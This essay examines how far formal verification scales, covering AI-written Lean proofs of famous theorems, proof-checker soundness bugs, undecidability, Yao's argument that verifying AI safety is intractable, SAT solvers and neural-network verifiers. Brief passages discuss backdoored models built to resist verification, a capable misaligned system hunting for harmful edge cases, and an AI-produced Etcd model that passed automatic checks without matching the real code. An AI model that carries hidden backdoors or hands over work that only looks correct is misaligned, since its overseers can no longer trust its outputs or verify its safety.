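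This ratio counts lines of proof per machine instruction, so it can't be compared directly with seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of C. One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions. If it becomes five, Claude wrote about 165 lines of proof per line of C, roughly seven times as many as the seL4 team. Yet the seL4 team proved much more, since their proof covers what the kernel does as well as showing that it doesn't crash. Human experts also have strong reasons to keep a proof short, because they have to write and maintain it. A model that can produce millions of lines has less need to look for a lemma that would replace a thousand of them. We therefore can't use these ratios to judge which programs were harder to verify, and a single ratio can't show how proof length grows as programs get longer.

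The project does show that a large total can come from many separate pieces of moderate size. A proof about one library doesn't depend on a proof about another, so a hundred more libraries would add roughly a hundred more pieces of work. Some of the groundwork, such as the mathematical model of the processor, serves every piece. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar effort for the processors in most desktop computers and servers, in which AI models and human experts are building a framework intended for reuse across programs. Building such a framework takes a lot of effort, like the nine person-years of groundwork for seL4, but the effort per program falls as more programs use it.

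The guarantees from the 239 proofs apply only to the chosen entry points, so a function that no fuzz test reaches could still crash. According to OpenNET, the proofs also leave out threads (parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory), code loaded only when the program starts, and hardware faults. Shared state makes proofs grow most in programs with threads, so these proofs do not test how well the method handles the hardest kind of connection between parts of a program.

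### When the specification is the long part

Specifying that a program never crashes takes a few lines, whether the program has a thousand lines or a million. Other properties need longer specifications. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard, but many programs have no written standard to check against. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the system.

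Python has a reference manual, but in unusual cases the correct behaviour is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) therefore had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they proved anything about it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16% of the program, and the project contained 613,318 lines of Lean. At that rate, all of CPython would need nearly four million lines.

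This forecast assumes that work on one function doesn't add to the work on another, which is plausible while the agents take functions one at a time. Proofs about how the functions behave together could take more work. Some of the project's 418 bug reports show where the difficulty would arise. Andrews and Zhang describe odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is being searched for it. Each piece of code involved may be short, and correct as long as nothing else touches its data, so the fault appears only when something else does.

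## What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

Nobody will ever read most of the millions of lines of proof that AI models now write. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) raised this problem in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, and thought that it ruled out program verification altogether. They argued that a proof becomes credible only when people read it, discuss it and use it, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do so.

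### The objection that nobody reads the proof

De Millo and colleagues started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician who finds a proof explains it to colleagues, then writes it up for referees. Others put it in their own terms, look for new proofs, generalise the theorem and use it in their work. This process catches mistakes that a first reading misses. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

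A program proof gets no such attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The proof is a long chain of simple substitutions. It contains no idea that anyone would want to explain to a friend, and the programmer can only take it on faith.

They also predicted that no real program would ever receive the message, and saw no reason to think that many small proofs could add up to a big one. seL4 and CompCert have since shown otherwise. But the objection about belief still needs an answer, because seL4's 200,000 lines of proof are no easier to read. The objection is another form of the argument from size, in which N is the length of the proof and the work of reading it grows with N.

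### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule allows adding "Q" to a list that already contains "P" and "if P then Q". To check a use of this rule, a program looks up the two earlier statements and confirms that their parts match. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean, or why the author wanted Q. A proof with a million steps takes a million such checks, but the program that makes them is no longer than one for a ten-step proof.

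A proof checker is a program that does this for every step. The computer scientist Robin Milner worked out how to build one safely about half a century ago (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). He put the rules in a small, protected part of the software, now called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), and allowed only that part to create theorems. The rest of the software can contain any number of mistakes, and the person or AI model proposing the steps can make them too, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

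A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the proof's author or read the proof, but still has to trust everything that must be right for the checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. This trusted base includes the checker, the computer that runs it, the axioms, and the statement proved, with all its definitions. For a proof about a program, it also includes the mathematical model of the programming language or processor. An engineer relying on a checked proof about the weather station's procedure "largest" would read the precondition and postcondition but could skip the induction.

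The same checker handles every proof, so many people have a reason to examine it, attack it and write competing checkers. De Millo and colleagues would call trust in the checker blind faith, but their own paper similarly recommends that programmers rely on general, widely reused tools, because each use exposes a tool to more scrutiny.

### Fermat and Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. In 1993, a reviewer's question about the first version of Andrew Wiles's proof exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a version of the proof for Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems that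 the final proof uses.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check the proof in Lean, but the check quickly ran out of memory. It succeeded on a machine that Anthropic then lent Buzzard, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that its final theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, a mathematics library maintained by human experts. That statement is a line or two long, regardless of the proof's length.

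The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, was a harder test because no accepted proof existed beforehand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

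Mathematicians came to believe the proof within a day. Dozens of people ran the files through Lean, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mathematicians went through the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues described, but they applied it to the statement and the checkers, and relied on software to check the 17 million lines.

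Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long at the moment" and expected others to simplify it. Five days later, a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length, appeared in lsernau's *grh-lean*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too.

The same theorem can therefore have proofs of different lengths. One of them is the shortest from a given set of axioms and library, but people seldom know how long it is, and a proof they have found gives only an upper limit. Other AI-written proofs contain many unnecessary lines. Lines left over from failed attempts make up about 7% of the Fermat proof, not counting boilerplate. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

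An even longer proof about the Riemann hypothesis establishes much less. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a simple known family, lie on one vertical line. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a Lean library that confirms this for the roughly 250 million zeros up to a height of 10<sup>8</sup>. The library has 66 million lines of code, excluding documentation and blank lines, and took a supercomputer 240,000 processor-hours to build. Infinitely many zeros lie above that height. The 76,000-line proof covers every zero because it uses a structure that they all share.

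De Millo and colleagues were right that a proof nobody has read gives little understanding. Mathematicians had a guarantee that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct before they had an explanation of it. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide to the argument, but the November 22 version still rests on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

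### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. While processing certain complicated definitions, the kernel dropped part of the definition before checking it. An author could hide a malformed expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would have "proved" anything. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the fault.

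Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different fault. Paulson took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But the notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference describe a later fault that nanoda shared. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz fault because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Separately written software doesn't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson found with 27 versions of one program.

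These faults were in the checker, and short proofs could exploit them. The Collatz exploit also required someone to bypass Lean's usual front end and send the kernel a deliberately malformed definition. Someone writing an honest proof has no reason to do this, however long the proof is. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

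One fault did depend on size. Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory to determine when it can reuse the space. It stored the count in 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow the count. Lean would then reuse memory that still held part of a proof. A small proof could not create that many references. The fix took a few lines of code, though, and nanoda did not have the fault.

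In October, Lean's developers released checkers that come with their own proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's supervision. Its proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided a standard form of set theory is consistent. It checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A fault in the software that runs Lean programs is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

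This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. However, a fault in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if con-leche's proof happened to depend on it. Very large proofs are also hard for independent checkers to handle. De Moura writes that the present method won't cope with the billion-line libraries that people now propose, and he wants checkers that can add new material without starting again.

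### What lies beneath a verified program

The trusted base is larger for a program than for a theorem, because a program also depends on whatever runs it. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data, for any data under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent that did not know about the proofs ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

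It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. A malicious file could specify a size of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, and the sum would wrap round to 23. The runtime would then set aside 23 bytes and read far more data into them. The same wrap-around affects the one-line adding program. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

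The agent also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip if its headers listed several exabytes of data. The fault was in the code that reads headers, which no proof covered. Keles therefore recommends that people name the properties that have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles adds that developers can shrink the trusted base by proving facts about compiled machine instructions, as Anthropic and Theorem did for their crash proofs. Developers who do this no longer need to trust the compiler, but they still need accurate models of the processor and the operating system.

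A valid proof about a model may not apply to the real system if the model is inaccurate. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the method Etcd uses, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same research, formal models written by leading AI systems followed the rules of the modelling language almost perfectly, but scored only about 46% for agreement with the real programs. Running the model and the program on the same inputs can expose such differences, but can't prove that there are none.

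### Statements that don't mean what they seem to

A checker establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, not that it is the statement people care about. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents small files that appear to prove absurdities. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, so 2, 4 and 5 all equal 0. Another changes the meaning of the plus sign. A third proves that 1 is prime, using a definition that doesn't require a prime to be at least 2. Lean and nanoda correctly accept all three, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice the trick.

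Such errors can also arise without intent to deceive. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

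How much a person has to read to check a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) compares several cases. Mathlib already contains everything needed to state Fermat's Last Theorem. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states it draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions.

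A reader can skip a machine-checked proof, however long, but still has to check its statement and every definition the statement relies on. For software, these can be long too. De Millo and colleagues noted that the payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, and a specification would have to include them all. Such a specification would be long, but accountants know what each rate should be and can check the rates one at a time.

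### Properties that nobody can yet state

Some properties have no formal specification to read, because nobody has written an acceptable definition of them. A model's honesty is one example, whereas a few lines are enough to specify that a program never crashes.

Specifying honesty as "every sentence the model outputs is true" would require a formal definition of truth that covers every sentence of English. Even with one, the specification would rule out honest mistakes and fiction, and it would allow a model to mislead people with carefully selected facts. "The model never asserts what it believes to be false" is closer to what we mean. But to prove this about a neural network, someone would have to define, in terms of its weights and activations, what the network believes and which of its outputs are assertions.

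This difficulty can arise in a program of any size. A ten-line program on a shop's website might tell every customer "this is the best kettle for you" and show the kettle with the highest profit margin. Anyone can read the program and predict everything it will do, but nobody can prove whether it is honest until someone defines "best for you". If the shop defines it as "the cheapest kettle with the features the customer ticked", the program is easy to check, and it fails. The same specification would work for a trillion-parameter language model that only recommended kettles, because an ordinary program could check each recommendation against the price list before the customer saw it.

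General-purpose models are harder to specify because people use them for so many tasks, many of which have no agreed standard of success. Keles makes a similar point about ordinary software by comparing it to a car. Engineers can say precisely what an engine must do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat, because comfort depends on taste. De Millo and colleagues held that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal, so no proof can cover it.

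Some researchers hope to specify safety itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world with a formal safety specification, then proving that an AI system's actions satisfy the specification. A forum post, *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, compares this with the simulations structural engineers use to estimate what loads a bridge can bear, but notes that the proposal aims at much stronger guarantees. The proof would inherit every error in the model of the world, just as a proof about Etcd would inherit errors in its model of Etcd. The world is also much harder to model than a processor, whose designers wrote down what each instruction does.

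Engineers can already prove narrower guarantees. Suppose a bank lets an AI model propose payments but passes every proposal to a short program, which rejects any payment over £100 or to an account that the customer has not approved. Engineers can prove that no such payment goes through, as long as the model has no other way to move money. The proof treats the model's output as an arbitrary string of text, so the same proof works for a model of any size. However, the model could still give the customer a dishonest reason for a £90 payment to an approved account.

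## Undecidability and worst-case hardness

A precise specification helps only if someone can find out whether the program meets it. Two theorems, from the 1930s and the 1950s, are only about methods that must work for every program, though people often cite them as proof that nobody can find this out. Both apply to short programs as much as to long ones.

### One method for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose such a program, H, exists. A second program, G, takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. G loops forever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops at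 once if H reports that it wouldn't. When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to every other property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a method could always determine whether a program outputs the square of its input. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that first runs P and then outputs the square of its own input. The new program outputs squares exactly when P stops, so the method would solve the halting problem.

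In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version for verification tools that return either "true" or "don't know". They show that no sound tool, meaning one that is right whenever it returns "true", can confirm every true statement about a property of this kind. A sound tool must therefore return "don't know" for some correct programs, but the theorem doesn't establish that these include any program people use. Astrée, for instance, confirmed that the Airbus software was free of certain errors.

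Symons and Horner present the halting problem as a verification task. They go further and write that no software that has to implement arithmetic can be completely verified, but the one-line adding program is a counterexample.

Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. In a 1947 lecture, which the essay quotes, Turing called it "essential in these theoretical arguments that the memory should be infinite". A program with b bits of memory and no further input has at most 2<sup>b</sup> states. If it is still running after 2<sup>b</sup> steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same steps forever. With 20 bits, we can find out whether it halts by watching about a million steps. Similarly, if a language model's prompts and replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many prompts to try, so whether any of them leads to a particular output is decidable in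 principle.

This doesn't make it practical, since each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. The essay adapts Turing's proof to show that no method that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will stop within n steps can be much faster than running the program. This is also a limit on general methods. A program that counts down from 2<sup>64</sup> would run for centuries, but we can tell without running it that it will stop.

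### Short programs with hard questions

The same essay gives an example program of about ten lines. One procedure checks whether a number is prime, and another takes an even number, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so the program can crash only if the conjecture is false. When the essay appeared in 2016, the conjecture had been unresolved for more than 270 years.

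The essay concludes from this example, and from a theorem about networks of small machines, that correctness "doesn't decompose". The prime-checking procedure is easy to prove correct and has a one-line specification, but verifying the few lines that use it is as hard as settling the conjecture. seL4 and CompCert suggest that compositional proof usually keeps such pieces manageable, but no theorem guarantees this.

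Turing machines allow an exact comparison between a program's size and how hard its behaviour is to predict. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and its program is a table of rules. In the simplest kind, the tape holds only 0s and 1s, and the table has two rules for each control state, one for each symbol. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which control state comes next. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the number of control states is an intrinsic measure of complexity if the tape starts blank, because the designer can't hide any of the program in the input.

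In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Aaronson describe a machine with 5,372 control states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. They didn't need to program the function whose zeros the hypothesis describes. They used an equivalent statement, that for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n<sup>2</sup>/2)<sup>2</sup> < 36n<sup>3</sup>,

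where δ(n) is a whole number calculated from the primes below n. The machine tests n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts if the inequality ever fails.

Later in May 2016, Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* a version with 744 control states, built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear. Its program has 1,488 rules. A table kept by bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies small Turing machines, lists versions with 120 control states from September 2026 and 95 from October. Nobody knew whether any of these machines would halt until November 20, when Alpöge released the proof of the hypothesis, which implies that they all run forever. The 744-state machine had not changed since 2016, so its size can't explain why people could predict its behaviour only after the proof.

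Machines of the same size also vary widely in how hard they are to verify. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled whether each machine with five control states halts when it starts on a blank tape. There are 21<sup>10</sup> such machines, about 17 trillion, but leaving out redundant ones reduced the number to examine to 181,385,789. No single method can handle Turing machines of every size, so the researchers wrote a series of programs that each settle the question for a large family of machines. Most of these programs look for an invariant, which here is a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts.

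All the programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Another has only ten rules, but its machine-checked proof is almost 7,000 lines long. The results give a simple test for whether a five-state machine will halt, because any that is still running after 47,176,870 steps never will. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this. Blanchard and colleagues also list six-state machines whose behaviour they believe poses a hard mathematical problem.

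The standard axioms of mathematics, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), can't determine whether some small machines halt. One such machine lists everything that follows from the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Yedidia and Aaronson's version needed almost 8,000 control states. O'Rear soon reduced this to 1,919, which the essay compares to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. Blanchard and colleagues give 748, and bbchallenge lists a machine from October 2026 with 215.

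The limit on what can be proved about such a program depends on the axioms used, so the essay goes too far in concluding that mathematics can never prove how the program behaves. Anyone who adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" can prove in a few lines that the machine never halts, and people who trust proofs in ZF already believe that axiom. The limit also does not apply to bounded runs. A record of a machine's first billion steps proves whether it halts within them.

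### Yao's argument

Most real systems have finite memory and bounded runs, so undecidability is not the main obstacle to verifying them. Yao therefore bases *The Alignment Trap* on worst-case hardness, arguing that as AI systems become more capable, they need to be almost perfectly safe, but checking whether they are that safe becomes intractable.

Yao calls a system's rule for turning inputs into outputs its policy. A harm function gives each output a number, and the output is safe if that number is zero. The alignment error is the share of inputs that lead to an unsafe output. It equals the failure rate if we weight the inputs by the operational profile. A class of systems has expressiveness m if, for any m inputs, its systems can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Yao assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause catastrophic harm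 on any input.

The first half of the argument is a theorem that the maximum acceptable error tends to zero as capability grows, so any fixed error above zero eventually becomes too risky. The theorem mainly assumes that the possible damage grows without limit, and that the acceptable probability of a catastrophe shrinks towards zero as the damage grows. The second assumption is based on curves that safety engineers use to relate the acceptable frequency of an accident to the number of deaths.

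This proof also depends on every non-zero error carrying some risk, however capable the system is. But Yao accepts elsewhere that some systems have a buffer within which errors do no serious harm. For those systems, the error never has to be smaller than the buffer. The damage may also be limited. For example, a model that can act only through a payment filter capped at £100 can't make larger payments, however capable it becomes. Even without a cap like this, the number of people who could die is finite, so a curve based on deaths never reaches zero.

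The second half is the claim that verification is coNP-complete once a system is expressive enough. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has short evidence that anyone can check quickly, such as an input on which the system is unsafe. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. The formula "a or not a" is always true, but "a or b" is false when both variables are false.

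Yao's proof turns any formula with m variables into a policy that reads m bits. The policy gives a safe output if those bits make the formula true and an unsafe one if they make it false. For example, the policy for "a or b" is unsafe on one of its four inputs, where a and b are both false. A policy is safe on every input only if its formula is always true. Otherwise, it is unsafe on at least one of its 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so its error is at least 2<sup>−m</sup>. Anyone who could always tell whether the error was below a threshold smaller than 2<sup>−m</sup> could therefore tell whether a formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

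In the proof, m is the number of bits in an input, but in the definition of expressiveness it is the number of inputs. If m is the number of inputs, a tester could simply try them all one at a time. The argument works if m means bits and the systems can represent any short formula, which even small neural networks can do. It then shows that, for large enough m, any given method will be slow on some policy in the family, unless someone finds a fast method for all coNP problems. It doesn't show that any particular trained model is one of the slow cases. Nobody built that model from a hard formula, and the theorem can't be used to tell whether training has produced something equally difficult.

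The theorem also covers only error rates below 2<sup>−m</sup> for m-bit inputs. Since 2<sup>−30</sup> is less than one in a billion, the proof does not apply to a typical safety requirement, such as one failure in a billion, once inputs have 30 bits or more. With 29 bits or fewer, there are at most 537 million inputs, and a computer that runs a billion tests a second could try them all in about half a second. Yao nevertheless writes that such a requirement falls "squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system". For a language model that chooses among 100,000 possible pieces of text at each position, there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> prompts of a thousand pieces, so the theorem covers only error rates below 10<sup>−5,000</sup>.

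Random testing can bound an error rate whatever m is, even if other proofs show that it is hard to decide with certainty whether the rate is above or below one in a billion. Worst-case hardness is a serious obstacle only to a guarantee that covers every input.

Several of the paper's other theorems are about how rare safe systems are. One theorem assumes that exactly one of the yes-or-no functions of m bits is safe, so safe policies make up a fraction 2<sup>−2<sup>m</sup></sup> of the total. Exactly one function adds two 64-bit numbers correctly, and it is just as rare among the alternatives. Engineers still build adders routinely because they don't choose circuits at random, and training doesn't choose functions at random either.

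Another theorem states that the weight settings that make a network safe with a margin to spare have zero volume in the space of all possible settings. The proof does not account for networks whose margin is larger than required. If an output must stay below 10 and never exceeds 7, it will stay below 10 after any small enough change to the weights, so the safe settings fill a region with some volume. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies met the safety threshold, whereas random sampling would almost never find a member of a set with zero volume.

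Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may not be typical. Quicksort, for example, can take time proportional to the square of a list's length, but people use it to sort lists because it is fast on average. Yao replies that advanced AI is different, because a capable system with the wrong goals will search for edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case.

This argument confuses the worst input for a model with the worst model for a verifier. If something is searching for harmful inputs, a guarantee that covers every input is more valuable than a low failure rate. But the search doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model harder to verify. Someone who designs the model can make it harder to verify, as the cryptographic backdoors show. Yao also gives a backdoor construction and claims that detecting it requires exponential effort, but it makes the policy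 catastrophic on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time.

### Formulas with millions of variables

Checking Yao's constructed policies is a natural task for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver can show that a formula is always true by showing that no values make its negation true. The solver's problem, satisfiability (SAT), is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Yet Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that solvers routinely settle formulas with millions of variables from hardware checking, software analysis and planning. The four-million-variable formula from bounded model checking was one of these.

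Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, then picks a value for another. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which choices caused it and adds a new condition, called a clause, that rules out that combination. Then it goes back to an earlier point and continues. One learned clause can eliminate an enormous number of combinations that the solver would otherwise have to try.

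Some much smaller formulas are far harder. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) asks whether the numbers from 1 to 161 can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c. The formula has 805 variables, one for each pair of a number and a colour, and a dozen lines of code can generate it. Heule found that ordinary solvers could not realistically settle it. He used a specialised method to prove that no such colouring exists, but this took more than 14 years of processor time and produced a proof of two petabytes. For 160 numbers, a solver can find a colouring in under a minute.

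*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports the same pattern in solver competitions, where many formulas designed as puzzles are much smaller than the industrial ones but very hard for the same solvers.

Researchers have tried for decades to identify the structure that makes industrial formulas easy to solve. One candidate is modularity, the extent to which variables form clusters with few connections between them. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that other researchers had constructed highly modular formulas that still need exponentially long proofs. Li and Chung's team instead measured clusters within clusters, and their model accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time across a large set of formulas. They doubted that any small set of measures could separate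 all the easy formulas from the hard ones.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, studied how solving time grows with size. For each of 766 circuits from a hardware-checking competition, they generated one formula per step from 1 to 100, which encodes whether the circuit can violate its specification at that step. The formulas for one circuit differ mainly in length.

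| Growth of solving time with formula size | Circuits |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 |
| Faster than linear, but polynomial | 268 |
| Exponential | 148 |
| Unclassified | 17 |

These labels come from fitting curves to measured times, so they may not hold beyond 100 steps. Still, the linear and exponential groups did not differ obviously in structure. Both had high modularity, a similar ratio of clauses to variables, and low treewidth, which measures how far a network of connections is from a branching tree. For one circuit, solving time grew exponentially for odd numbers of steps and linearly for even ones.

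The measure that did separate the two groups resembles the carry in an adder. Singh and colleagues cut a formula into chunks and work through them in order. After each chunk, they need a summary of everything learned so far that matters to the remaining chunks. The summary may mention only variables that the remaining chunks share with the earlier ones, and it must be strong enough to contradict the rest of the formula. They call the chunks and summaries together a proofdoor. If a formula with n variables has k chunks, and each summary has at most c clauses, they prove that the formula has a proof whose length is at most proportional to

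n × 3<sup>w+s</sup> × k × c.

w measures how interconnected each chunk is, and s is the largest number of clauses from one summary that any clause in the next summary depends on. The bound grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with w + s. The factor 3<sup>w+s</sup> is about 59,000 when w + s is 10 and about 10<sup>19</sup> when it is 40.

Zhang and colleagues found that the summaries usually stayed about the same size from step to step in the linear group, while most in the exponential group grew exponentially. The evidence is incomplete because the summaries are hard to compute, and the computation often ran out of time or memory, especially in the exponential group. They also sampled only a few possible summaries, so a hard formula could have a small proofdoor that they missed.

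Solving time for formulas from the linear group rose by 738% on average when their clauses and the terms within each clause were shuffled, and true and false were occasionally swapped for a variable. These changes left each formula's size and underlying logical problem the same. A formula can therefore have a short proof that a solver fails to find quickly because the order of the formula's parts leads the solver to make poor guesses.

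Singh and colleagues prove that no method can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its proofs stay polynomial in length. Engineers usually find out whether formulas are easy by running a solver.

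## Automatic verifiers for neural networks

Verifiers for neural networks perform a search much like a SAT solver's. A neuron that may be on or off gives the verifier two cases to check, as a variable that may be true or false does for a solver. But a verifier checks one set of inputs at a time, and many neurons may never change state within that set. The argument from size may therefore be weaker than the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> combinations allowed by a million on-or-off neurons would suggest.

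### Local robustness

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust if its answer stays right for every input within a small distance of a given one. Suppose a network correctly recognises a frog in a small photograph of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If every value may stay the same or move up or down by one, there are 3<sup>3,072</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>1,465</sup>. The network is locally robust at this radius if it recognises a frog in all of them.

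Let x be an input, c its correct class and ε a radius. A neural network is locally robust at x if it assigns class c to every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. A verifier tries to prove local robustness or find a counterexample, but may run out of time before doing either. Verifiers can also handle other specifications of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output lies in that one".

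### A network small enough to verify by hand

Engineers call the common type of neuron, which passes on its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, a ReLU. Consider a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> − 2)

y = 4h<sub>1</sub> − 4h<sub>2</sub> − 9h<sub>3</sub> + 1

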